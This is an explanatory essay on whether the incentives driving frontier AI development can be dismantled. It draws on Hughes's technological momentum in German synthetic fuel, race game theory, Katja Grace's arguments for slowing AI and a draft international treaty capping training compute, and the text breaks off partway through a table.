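# Can the incentives behind a technology be dismantled? What containing advanced AI would require

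## Technological momentum, incentives and containment

Containment is the attempt to keep a technology under control, up to the point of preventing its development. It is hard because several groups often have reasons to advance the same technology. Companies earn money from it, armed forces gain strength, scientists build careers, and each fears that a rival will get there first. Whether anyone can dismantle such incentives is an old question in the history of technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical one, because some of the people who build AI also warn about it, yet their companies continue to develop it. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023) that containment was on the face of it impossible, then in the next sentence that it must be possible.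 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026).

### Hydrogenation in Germany

In a 1969 article on German industry between 1898 and 1933, the American historian Thomas Hughes gave the name "technological momentum" to what such incentives become once they have factories and trained people behind them. His case was hydrogenation, the treatment of a raw material with hydrogen gas under high pressure and heat, with a catalyst to speed the reaction. He began with the Nuremberg trial at which prosecutors accused representatives of the chemical combine IG Farben of conspiring with the Nazis to arm Germany. Hughes thought the charge was partly wrong. According to the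 Swedish historian Sundin's summary in *Syntetisk bensin*, he argued that a kind of inertia in the technical system had carried the firm's chemists and engineers towards the regime.

The system grew up around ammonia. Shortly before and during the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber and the engineer Carl Bosch worked out how to make it from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air. Haber got the reaction to work in the laboratory, and Bosch, at the chemical firm BASF, had to find suitable catalysts and build reactors that could withstand the pressure, heat and corrosive gases. Ammonia is used to make both fertiliser and explosives, so a country at war wanted a lot of it.

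After the war, BASF had high-pressure plant, staff who knew how to run it, and more research skill than the peacetime uses of ammonia required. Its chemists looked for other things to make. In 1923 Matthias Pier produced methanol at about 400 °C, first at 1,000 atmospheres and then at 200. Within six months BASF was using the process on an industrial scale at Leuna, where it already made ammonia. Petrol from coal soon followed, according to a wartime summary of Pier's work in the Fischer-Tropsch Archive (1942).

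The idea of making petrol from coal came from outside the firm. Friedrich Bergius had patented a method in 1913, but his factory near Mannheim did not run continuously until 1921, and its petrol was too poor to compete with ordinary petrol. In 1925, the year BASF and seven other companies merged into IG Farben, he handed the work to Bosch. Two years later IG Farben built a larger plant at Leuna, which could soon make 300,000 cubic metres of petrol a year, roughly as much as Sweden imported.

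Then the commercial case collapsed. High costs had already nearly ended the plan, as HKW's *The Magnifying Glass* relates, and now the Depression and falling oil prices threatened the company's entire investment. In 1933 IG Farben signed the Gasoline Agreement with the new Nazi government, hoping for guaranteed sales. Shortly before, the party had agitated against the company and denounced Bosch as a liberal. But Germany had abundant coal and no large oil deposits, as *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) points out, and a state preparing for war had an obvious use for domestically produced fuel. Eleven more plants went up during the 1930s. In 1944 German output passed three million cubic metres, most of it aviation fuel.

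The case is instructive because the interests reinforced one another. The company had sunk capital into equipment with only one kind of use, the chemists had a technique and wanted problems to use it on, and the state wanted the product for military reasons. None of them needed to share the others' aims. Hayes, in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, finds that Bosch opposed the Nazis yet laid the basis on which they later recruited his industry.

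Later historians have qualified Hughes's account. Hayes calls the 1969 article path-breaking but holds that his own research supersedes it. He cites evidence that IG Farben had still not recovered its costs by 1945, which makes profit alone a poor explanation of why the firm kept going. Sundin accepts the thesis for Germany but objects that it can make synthetic petrol look like a Nazi concern, when Britain, Italy, Japan and other countries short of oil were interested too. Sweden's engineering academy spent years trying to make motor fuel from wood, with no comparable industry pushing for it. Momentum therefore explains well why a German company was ready to supply petrol made from coal, but less well why governments wanted it, and they could go on wanting it even if every company lost interest.

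### Momentum, determinism and choice

Momentum differs from technological determinism, the belief that technology is an independent force and the ultimate cause of social change. Hughes rejected that belief, and his best evidence came from electricity. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated supply from several large power stations, while Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. British engineers were as good as American ones and had access to the same machines. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) attributes the difference to laws that Parliament passed from 1882 onwards to keep electricity within local government boundaries, some of which were medieval in origin.

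The social construction of technology, a school of thought at the opposite end from determinism, holds that the interests of social groups shape what gets built. Its stock example is the nineteenth-century bicycle. Racing cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men posed different problems for the makers, and the design that survived owed much to which groups had most influence. Momentum draws on both positions and holds that the balance between them shifts over time. People can steer a young system fairly freely. Once it is large, engineers have trained for it, factories make its special parts and banks have lent against it, so changing course is much harder, though still possible. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) stresses that, on this view, people still strategise and choose within limits that the existing system sets.

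The distinction matters because the belief that a technology is inevitable can itself drive the technology. Technology and Society, the magazine that reported Amodei's estimate, complains that American politicians and technologists talk about AI as an outside force to which people can only adapt, while most scholars of technology disagree. It draws a parallel with the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. The warning raised fears of a German bomb and led to the American bomb project, although Germany, it turned out, never mounted a sustained effort of its own.

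If a technology's momentum builds with time, it should be controlled early, but David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. He called it the dilemma of control: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). In his example, a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Decades later, the pollution was obvious, but whole economies depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason for the later difficulty: by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it, and they obstruct control.

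AI fits the Collingridge dilemma imperfectly. Its builders have described possible catastrophes in advance, which nobody did for the car in 1908, so early ignorance of the harms is less complete than Collingridge assumed. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a demonstrated harm, and the constituencies with a stake in AI grow while people argue over it.

### Making and running a frontier model

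A modern general-purpose AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. The developer repeatedly runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these models at a given time.

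Making an advanced AI model takes chips, money and researchers. Developers install specialised chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. They need money early because somebody must buy the chips and electricity before there is a model to sell. The researchers decide what data to use, how to arrange the training and what to do when it goes wrong. Some of their knowledge is in published papers and some is in their heads. AI developers are in a fairly similar position to BASF in 1919, with costly plant, specialised skill and an organisation that can turn both to the next product when the present one is finished.

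Compute is the field's word for processing power, which people count either in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training at six operations per parameter for each token of data, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take an invented model with one trillion parameters and twenty trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

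A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years for this, so 40,000 such chips would need about three months.

Running the finished model is called inference, and by the same rule of thumb it takes about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the invented model takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training the model took as much compute as sixty billion such answers. One copy of the model would fit on a dozen or so chips, but a company with many millions of users needs a great many copies. Models that work through a problem at length before answering also use far more tokens than appear in the answer.

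This asymmetry affects every proposal for control. A frontier training run is a large industrial undertaking that needs a building, a power supply and substantial funding, but a single running copy is easy to hide. The model's weights are a file, and some developers publish theirs, which is known as releasing open weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model or alter it, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The plant at Leuna could not be copied this way, so another country that wanted to make petrol from coal had to build its own reactors.

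### What containment can mean

Suleyman gives two importantly different definitions of containment. His 2023 article defines it as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" to constrain and control technology. He prefers the image of guardrails that keep people in charge, and warns against picturing a magic box with the technology sealed inside, which he thinks might be needed only for things like rogue malware or pathogens. A passage from his book *The Coming Wave*, reprinted in *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment, which can include stopping its spread.

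A country could have many mechanisms for containing a technology and still be unable to contain it. Containment also requires someone able to carry it out, and Suleyman concedes that there is no functioning "we" to do so worldwide. He proposes building one. In *AI's Wave*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs found many of his proposals naive and doubted that any existing state or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development worldwide. That is a fair objection to the idea that containment can be achieved globally, but it has less force against the mechanisms, some of which a single government can set up by itself.

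The word also covers aims that people often run together:

- Preventing development means that nobody builds the technology, or nobody builds it beyond some level. For AI this would be a binding halt on training above a set capability or amount of compute.
- Slowing development leaves the destination open and changes the date, so that safety research, law and public understanding have longer to catch up.
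- Limiting spread accepts that someone has the technology and tries to keep it from others, for instance by guarding a model's weights or refusing to sell chips abroad.
- Limiting use lets the technology exist and circulate but forbids certain applications. The European Union's AI Act does this when it bans uses that carry what it calls unacceptable risk.

A government can pursue one of these while working against another. A country may use export controls to keep chips from a rival while speeding up its own training. In 2023 Suleyman described Chinese policy as having two tracks, a regulated civilian one and an unrestrained military-industrial one. This amounts to limiting use in one area and encouraging development in another. Limits on use also do little to slow momentum, because the data centres, investment and research teams behind the permitted applications keep growing. Limits on spread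 have to work before a model's weights are published, because open weights cannot be recalled.

### Acting on an incentive

There are three ways to counter an incentive: remove it, outweigh it, or block the means of acting on it. Removing an incentive means changing the situation so that the reason for acting disappears. For example, a laboratory that races only because it fears a rival would have no reason to race if it could see that the rival had stopped. Outweighing an incentive means leaving the reward in place but adding a stronger deterrent, such as taxes, legal liability or the threat of prison, or offering a better reward for doing something else. Blocking the means leaves people wanting the technology as much as before but denies them something they need to build it, such as chips.

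The German case contains some of each. Cheap imported oil outweighed the commercial reason for making petrol from coal until the state offered to guarantee sales. Secure access to foreign oil might have removed much of the state's reason, but it would not have changed the chemists' wish to use their technique. A government that wanted the fuel just as much but lacked IG Farben's reactors, catalysts and experienced staff would have been unable to make it for years.

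The methods also fail differently. A blocked party keeps its motive and looks for a way round, so the block has to hold for as long as the motive lasts. A penalty may become too small as the prize grows. Removing an incentive would be the most durable of the three, but where several interests support the same technology, it means removing several incentives at once. When falling oil prices removed the business case for making petrol from coal in the early 1930s, the military case was enough to keep the plants running and to build eleven more.

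## The view that the incentives are too strong to remove

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI also think that nobody can stop it. They think that anyone who stops loses ground to someone who continues, and that nobody can change everyone's incentives at the same time. Suleyman and Bhaskar give the best-known version of this view in the chapter "Unstoppable Incentives" of *The Coming Wave* (2023). They would like to be wrong, and the last part of their book is a ten-step plan for containment.

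### Five incentives

The book's opening chapter lists three incentives behind AI and synthetic biology: geopolitical competition, enormous financial rewards, and an open research culture that nobody directs. Readingraphics' *Book Summary* includes the other two from the full list, ego and the wish to solve global problems.

Governments want to be at the frontier for pride as well as security. Scientists make their names by publishing, so a useful method soon reaches people its inventor cannot restrain. People are also driven by ego, the wish to be the one who makes the breakthrough. The humanitarian motive is the hardest to argue with because it is a good one, and calling the industry greedy will not stop someone who works on AI to cure diseases. When Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, he hoped that AI would help with climate change, ageing populations and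 the food supply, and he still thinks the world needs such benefits.

The blog survival8 (2026), in a summary of the chapter, lists what dismantling these incentives would involve: ending geopolitical rivalry, redesigning global capitalism, curbing research culture and restraining ego, while the planet's urgent problems would still need solving. No government could do all of that, but containment requires less. Governments have cut pollution with fines and inspections even though factory owners still want to save money on waste disposal. To show that containment is impossible, one has to show both that the motives will last and that nobody can outweigh them or block the means of acting on them.

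### Control against advantage

Suleyman answers that the governments that would have to impose restraint also want the technology for themselves. "Advantage and control point in opposing directions", he writes. He also argues that regulation does not make a technology less useful to armies and offers companies nothing to replace the money they would give up.

A government that fears cyberattacks by AI could forbid anyone to train a model that is good at breaking into computers, but its own defenders would then lack a tool that foreign attackers might have. It could exempt its security services, but then the work would continue in secret. The government needs one policy to protect against the technology and a different one to protect against other people who have it. This problem was milder with chemical weapons, because they have limited advantages and many drawbacks, whereas a lead in AI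 promises both wealth and military strength. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a similar trilemma in which governments have to encourage enough innovation to stay ahead of China, prevent a national-security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public.

Restricting a technology does not always conflict with the advantage of owning it, however. Limits on its spread can benefit the owner by protecting its lead. Halts and slowdowns do conflict with that advantage, but only if whoever builds the technology will be able to control it, because a system its owner cannot control offers little advantage.

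Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier in October 2023, was more pessimistic than Suleyman. He found the ten steps generally sensible but suspected that political inertia and geopolitics would defeat them, and thought governments might manage to contain only the damage.

### Competition as a filter

A government could still decide to forgo an advantage. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, that would make such decisions matter less than they seem to. The term echoes biology, where an adaptationist explains a trait by the advantage it gave the animals that had it. In his account, most societies are free to ignore a new technology when it appears. But once one society adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, its neighbours have to copy the technology or lose resources to that society. After enough rounds,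 most of the surviving societies use the technology, whether or not anyone thought it a good idea.

Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, restated the point in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Critics of determinism say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He mentioned farming, which spread even though it probably made the median person's health and welfare worse for most of the time between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If Dafoe is right, farming could spread without improving people's lives, so long as it made farming societies stronger than their neighbours.

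A country could in principle write off the plant and skills that give its own industry what Hughes calls momentum, but the pressure Dafoe describes comes from outside the country and would remain.

Milner and Solstad offer some support for this view in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed the uptake of new technology, because leaders fear attack or coercion by other countries. But they also point out that most states get most of their technology from abroad, so their argument is mainly about copying what already exists. Dafoe's mechanism likewise starts only when somebody goes first. If very few parties can go first, as with frontier AI, an agreement among them could keep the process from starting.

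In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, writing as criticalmaas, collects cases of surprising technological divergence among premodern societies and argues that people have had more paths open to them than we naively assume. He also asks whether we can learn much about the modern era from them. That doubt is reasonable, because competition selects for useful technologies only when competitors are in contact. A society with distant or weak neighbours could do without a useful technology for a long time, but few countries are in that position now.

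This mechanism is more worrying when the danger is global, because selection works on differences between groups. If only reckless countries suffered for their recklessness, competition would eventually favour care. But a disaster that struck careful and reckless countries alike would give the careful ones no advantage, so competition would push everyone towards the more powerful technology without correcting for the risk.

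Dafoe still thinks effort can make a difference. In the same interview, he said that in crises a great deal has depended on the ideas and character of a few people, and that he had joined DeepMind partly to advise such people. He objects to spending effort where structural pressures will cancel it out.

### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture suggests that even if the leading countries agreed to stop, they would only delay the result. The conjecture, which appears in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), holds that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

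The conjecture is about capabilities, so it does not depend on any particular invention. If a government banned one method of building AI, researchers might reach the same capability by another. He reasons that short-term funding choices affect when a capability arrives, but general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making the neglected routes easier, until a tiny effort is enough.

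The condition requires only that research in general continue, not research on AI. A halt on large training runs would leave people free to make better chips, write better software and learn more about the brain, and each of these could make advanced AI cheaper to build. The halt would therefore become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. The conjecture would stop applying only if people gave up science and technology almost completely, which hardly anyone proposes.

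Bostrom grants that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though research went on. A permanent halt on AI would be an example of the second, so it would be circular to use the conjecture to prove that such a halt will fail. The conjecture also sets no date. Someone who believes it can still think that a halt would hold for fifty years, which might be long enough to make the technology safe. Bostrom also notes that having a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone can prevent AI forever, but it does little to show that nobody can delay it.

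### How the interests support one another

The argument that the incentives are too strong to remove relies heavily on the claim that they reinforce one another. In AI, the main cycle is that profit drives research, research leads to military uses, and military rivalry creates more opportunities for profit.

Companies spend their earnings, and money from investors who expect future earnings, on chips and researchers. The researchers' work is useful to armed forces even when nobody designed it for them. Ding and Dafoe (2023) write in *Engines of power* that the most profound military effects of technological change have arguably come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, more than from narrower inventions such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. If AI is like electricity in this respect, a government cannot easily keep the military benefit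 while giving up the commercial industry, because both depend on much the same models, chips and people.

A government that wants the best models for its armed forces has a reason to protect the companies that make them. It may buy from them, or spare them taxes and legal limits that it would impose on another industry. The companies can tell lawmakers that any restriction will help a foreign rival, and sometimes this will be true. Protected companies earn more and can pay for more research, which alarms the rival state and leads it to support its own companies.

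survival8 describes a smaller feedback loop among scientists. Academic prestige helps people found start-ups, and successful start-ups can pay for more research. Published research then helps competitors catch up, which makes the leaders more anxious to keep moving.

Removing any one incentive would leave others in place. If a state nationalised its AI companies and abolished their profits, its armed forces would still want the models and could employ the same researchers. If the great powers made peace, companies within each country would still compete for customers. Secrecy would slow the spread of methods, but the people who knew them would still have employers who wanted results. If every founder driven by vanity retired, others would replace them, some with good intentions. The German petrol plants similarly kept running after the commercial case for them had gone.

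The argument claims both that each incentive could drive the technology by itself and that the incentives depend on one another for their strength. This is a weak point, because the more they depend on one another, the less each could do alone. If profit pays for the research that armies use, then lower profits mean less research, unless a state is willing and able to make up the difference. Nazi Germany could do so for petrol by guaranteeing the sales of an existing industry, but a state replacing private investment at the AI frontier would have to find a very large sum every year. Removing one incentive would therefore leave the others in place, as the argument holds, but might weaken them.

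### A race between two rivals

A small game shows how much also depends on what the rivals believe. Two rivals, which could be companies or states, each decide whether to race or hold back. The prize is worth 100. A lone racer takes all of it, and the two split it equally if they both race or both hold back. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if neither races, 10% if one does and 20% if both do. A catastrophe costs each side 400, no matter who caused it. All these numbers are invented. Each side's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus the chance of catastrophe times the loss:

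- Both hold back: 50 − 0.02 × 400 = 42 each.
- One races alone: 100 − 0.10 × 400 = 60 for the racer, and 0 − 0.10 × 400 = −40 for the other.
- Both race: 50 − 0.20 × 400 = −30 each.

If the rival holds back, a side scores 60 by racing and 42 by holding back. If the rival races, it scores −30 by racing and −40 by holding back. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with −30 when they could have had 42. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither side is greedy or foolish. A promise to hold back does not help unless something enforces it, because a rival who believes the promise can race alone and score 60.

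Now raise the loss and leave everything else as it was:

| Loss from catastrophe | Both hold back | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race | Best choice for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 42 | 60 | −40 | −30 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 550 | 39 | 45 | −55 | −60 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| 800 | 34 | 20 | −80 | −110 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

If the loss is 800, neither side needs a treaty to hold back, because each does better by holding back whatever its rival does. Against a rival who holds back, racing gains 50 of the prize but raises the risk by eight percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the loss is below 50 ÷ 0.08 = 625. Against a rival who races, it also gains 50 but raises the risk by ten points, so it is worthwhile only if the loss is below 50 ÷ 0.10 = 500.

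Between 500 and 625 the game is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side wants to race while the other holds back, but neither wants both to race. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what. If both sides do this and follow through, they get the worst result in the row.

The prize and the rivalry are the same in every row of the table, and only the loss changes. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so the players' choices depend on how large they believe the loss would be. The argument from incentives is sound if they think the loss is fairly small compared with the prize, but it fails if they both think the loss is large enough.

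Both sides have to think so, however. If one side believes the loss is 400 and the other believes it is 800, the more worried side holds back while the other races and wins the prize. This still lowers the risk from 20% to 10%, but the worried side may not stay in power or in business for long.

The choice to race also depends on how much players think they add to the danger themselves. Suppose a second racer raised the risk only from 10% to 12%. Joining a rival's race would then be worthwhile at any loss below 50 ÷ 0.02 = 2,500. This is the reasoning behind the common defence that others will build the technology anyway. A company can think AI is extremely dangerous and still race if it thinks its own contribution hardly changes the risk.

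The size of the winner's prize is also open to dispute. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* asks whether AI has a finish line or whether progress is more of a continuum, and warns that talk of clear winners and losers increases the fear of being left behind. Suppose that a lone racer got 70 of the 100 and the other side still got 30. With the original loss of 400, racing alone would yield 30, less than the 42 from mutual restraint, and a side that held back while its rival raced would lose 10 instead of 30. Restraint would then be the better choice whether or not the rival raced. A collection of essays whose contributors include Harding, Turobov and Coyle (2026) questions the arms-race metaphor more generally. Questioning it has practical value because governments that believe in a winner-take-all race will behave as if they were in one.

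Beliefs about the loss are also hard to change. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a university seminar, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, where a professor argued that a single person could probably already kill a billion people with an engineered pathogen. The audience looked for reasons why this could not be true. Suleyman was shaken but kept quiet, and everyone went out to dinner. He calls this reaction pessimism aversion and thinks it is especially common among elites. If he is right, people shown good evidence that the loss is 800 may still act as if it were 400.

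### More racers, and what they know

Real races have more than two entrants, and racers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

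They looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Take an enmity of 1 and let skill vary between 0 and 2, so that it can count for up to twice as much as cutting corners. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
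| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, and that lead is likely to be small in a crowded field. But if teams know only their own skill, and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams neglect safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

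In the model, it is always safest if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues add that when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, so secrecy between rivals is not always the better policy.

Enmity is the factor people can most plausibly change, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. With five teams that don't know any team's skill, including their own, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster in the table from 60% to zero. The teams still compete, and each would still rather win. This result is awkward for the strong view because it means an incentive can become harmless long before it disappears.

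The finding about knowledge covers only what rivals learn about one another's skill, so it may not count against other kinds of openness between them. A team that learns a competitor is close behind has a reason to hurry. The model does not show how a team would respond to proof that a competitor had stopped, because every team in it is always racing.

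## The view that dangerous AI development can be stopped

Other people who fear advanced AI accept that the incentives are real but doubt that they settle whether its development can be stopped. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made this case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). People around her had spent some fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They knew this was extremely ambitious, yet they dismissed the idea of stopping dangerous AI because too many people would have to cooperate. Grace wanted them to judge both projects by the same standard. Her idea of slowing down includes halting whole categories of work until people are confident that they are safe.

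### Inevitability as an assumption

Grace thinks people tend to assume, without argument, that technology is inevitable. In her view, the world "barely pursues any technologies". Nobody builds useless machines, and she counts an AI that would kill its owner among them. Someone might build one by mistake, but people would have no economic incentive to build it once they understood what it did.

Useful technologies also advance more slowly than they could. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning and vaccines against strep A. That bacterium killed 500,000 people a year while American regulators banned human trials of the vaccines, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

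These examples show that a large potential benefit does not guarantee fast development. They are weaker evidence against the military competition that Dafoe describes, because lacking a strep vaccine does little to weaken a country militarily. Human genetic modification supports Grace's case better. She thinks it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any pursue it. But that advantage would take a generation to arrive, while a government might expect to benefit from a lead in AI within a few years.

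She also criticises the habit of treating every force as unlimited, which leads people to think that a regulation that misses one dangerous project, or a delay that cannot last forever, is worthless. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes from Bostrom's completion conjecture that restraint is pointless.

### A race that nobody survives

Grace's second argument is about whether a race is worth winning. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two sides, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side loses one unit if it builds weapons, and a side with more weapons than its rival takes ten units from the rival. Then she changes the rules so that if anyone builds, everyone loses ten units. A side that builds now loses its one unit on top of the ten, so neither side has a reason to start.

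Few people are that pessimistic, so she also considers a version in which building leads to disaster half the time, and otherwise the ordinary arms race goes on. On average, the two sides then get:

- Both hold back: 0 each.
- One builds alone: −1 for the builder and −10 for the other.
- Both build: −6 each.

Each side now does best by copying the other. This is the reverse of chicken, because a second builder in Grace's game adds no danger. Two frightened sides can therefore both hold back without anyone forcing them, provided each believes the other will too.

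Grace's numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. With these payoffs, both sides build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and neither builds if it is above 90%. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5–10%, well inside the range where both build. But she notes that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss from disaster were 100 units, a 10% chance of it would be enough that each side would do best to hold back if its rival did.

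The prospect of a worse disaster still gives a side no reason to hold back while its rival builds, because in this game the disaster is then equally likely whether or not that side builds too. Fear of AI can keep two sides from starting a race, but to stop one that has begun, each side also needs evidence that the other has stopped.

Grace adds that a side facing a determined racer may do better by working on safety than by racing. In a more elaborate model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of its safety work also benefits its rival. She supposes that unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the rival puts all its effort into speed, the other side's best choice is to put all of its own into safety. It gives up its 50% chance of winning, but making the rival's AI halfway safe is worth more. This result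 depends on the rival using the safety work. Grace says these models are flawed, but she thinks they are better than the intuition that one has to race.

### Restraint without a treaty

Grace suggests mostly mundane ways to slow AI, although she says people who hear the idea tend to imagine either terrorism or a utopian global agreement. Researchers can decline to work on dangerous systems, and funders can move their money to other research. Laboratories can publish less and agree in advance on what would make them pause. Governments can reduce the supply of chips. A journal could certify that a scientist made a discovery while withholding the details, so that the scientist would still get credit for secret work.

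She also points out that people coordinate all the time without signing anything. Hardly anyone eats sand, because it is in nobody's interest, and few people wear Victorian clothes, even among those who think they look better, because it would be strange. If AI is as dangerous as she fears, accurate information might be enough to produce much of the restraint needed, and governments with similar fears might pass similar laws without negotiating.

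Norms of this kind work well when a few exceptions do little harm, as when someone still wears a top hat. But a single company that ignored a norm against building superintelligence could threaten everybody. Informal restraint could still reduce the number of competitors, which usually makes a race safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it could not assure the remaining competitors that everyone else had stopped.

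### Objections and replies

A common objection is that if the United States slows down, China or a less careful company will take over. Grace replies that if only fear of China keeps America from accepting limits, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and the Americans would agree. This reasoning is sound, but it works only if both governments see their situation that way. Some company leaders seem to see it that way. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would arrange this themselves.

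Others told Grace that hardly anyone would believe the danger was real. She based her answer mostly on her experience that strangers and taxi drivers often readily agreed with her. That is weak evidence, and she admitted she was not very confident. She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would slow development by a decent amount.

Events since then support her about belief more than about action, because persuading people that there is a problem has turned out to be easier than getting a government to stop anything. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public supported it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills for a ban in both the United States and Britain. According to *70 UK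 lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to support the British bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

Some of Grace's colleagues worried that campaigning for restraint would betray their friends at AI companies. She thinks this gets the morality backwards, since nobody has a right to endanger the world and many AI researchers share the concern. She is right that "betrayal" is the wrong word but, as she grants, the researchers might still react badly.

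She also argues persuasively that even a couple of years' delay is worth the trouble. In that time safety research continues, politics changes and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. A delay is much less useful if nobody uses the time well.

Grace's answer to the worry about ignorant regulators is less convincing. She argues that obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work, so even clumsy rules would probably slow AI down. That may be true of the field as a whole, but a clumsy rule could also stop harmless work while missing dangerous work, and a halt has to catch dangerous work every time. She leaves open whether faster progress might be safer.

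### The draft agreement

Grace did not design a halt. The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty and a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until superintelligence can be made safe, which could take decades.

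They think the agreement has to be global because partial restraint would not gain much time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others did not, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The two countries would each have a veto on the governing council, and a technical body below it would run the system.

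Governments would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, and less than a hundredth of the hypothetical 1.2 × 10²⁶ run described earlier. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer was using only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead.

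**Consolidating the chips.** Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored data centre. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues' figures show why they chose such a low number:

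| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
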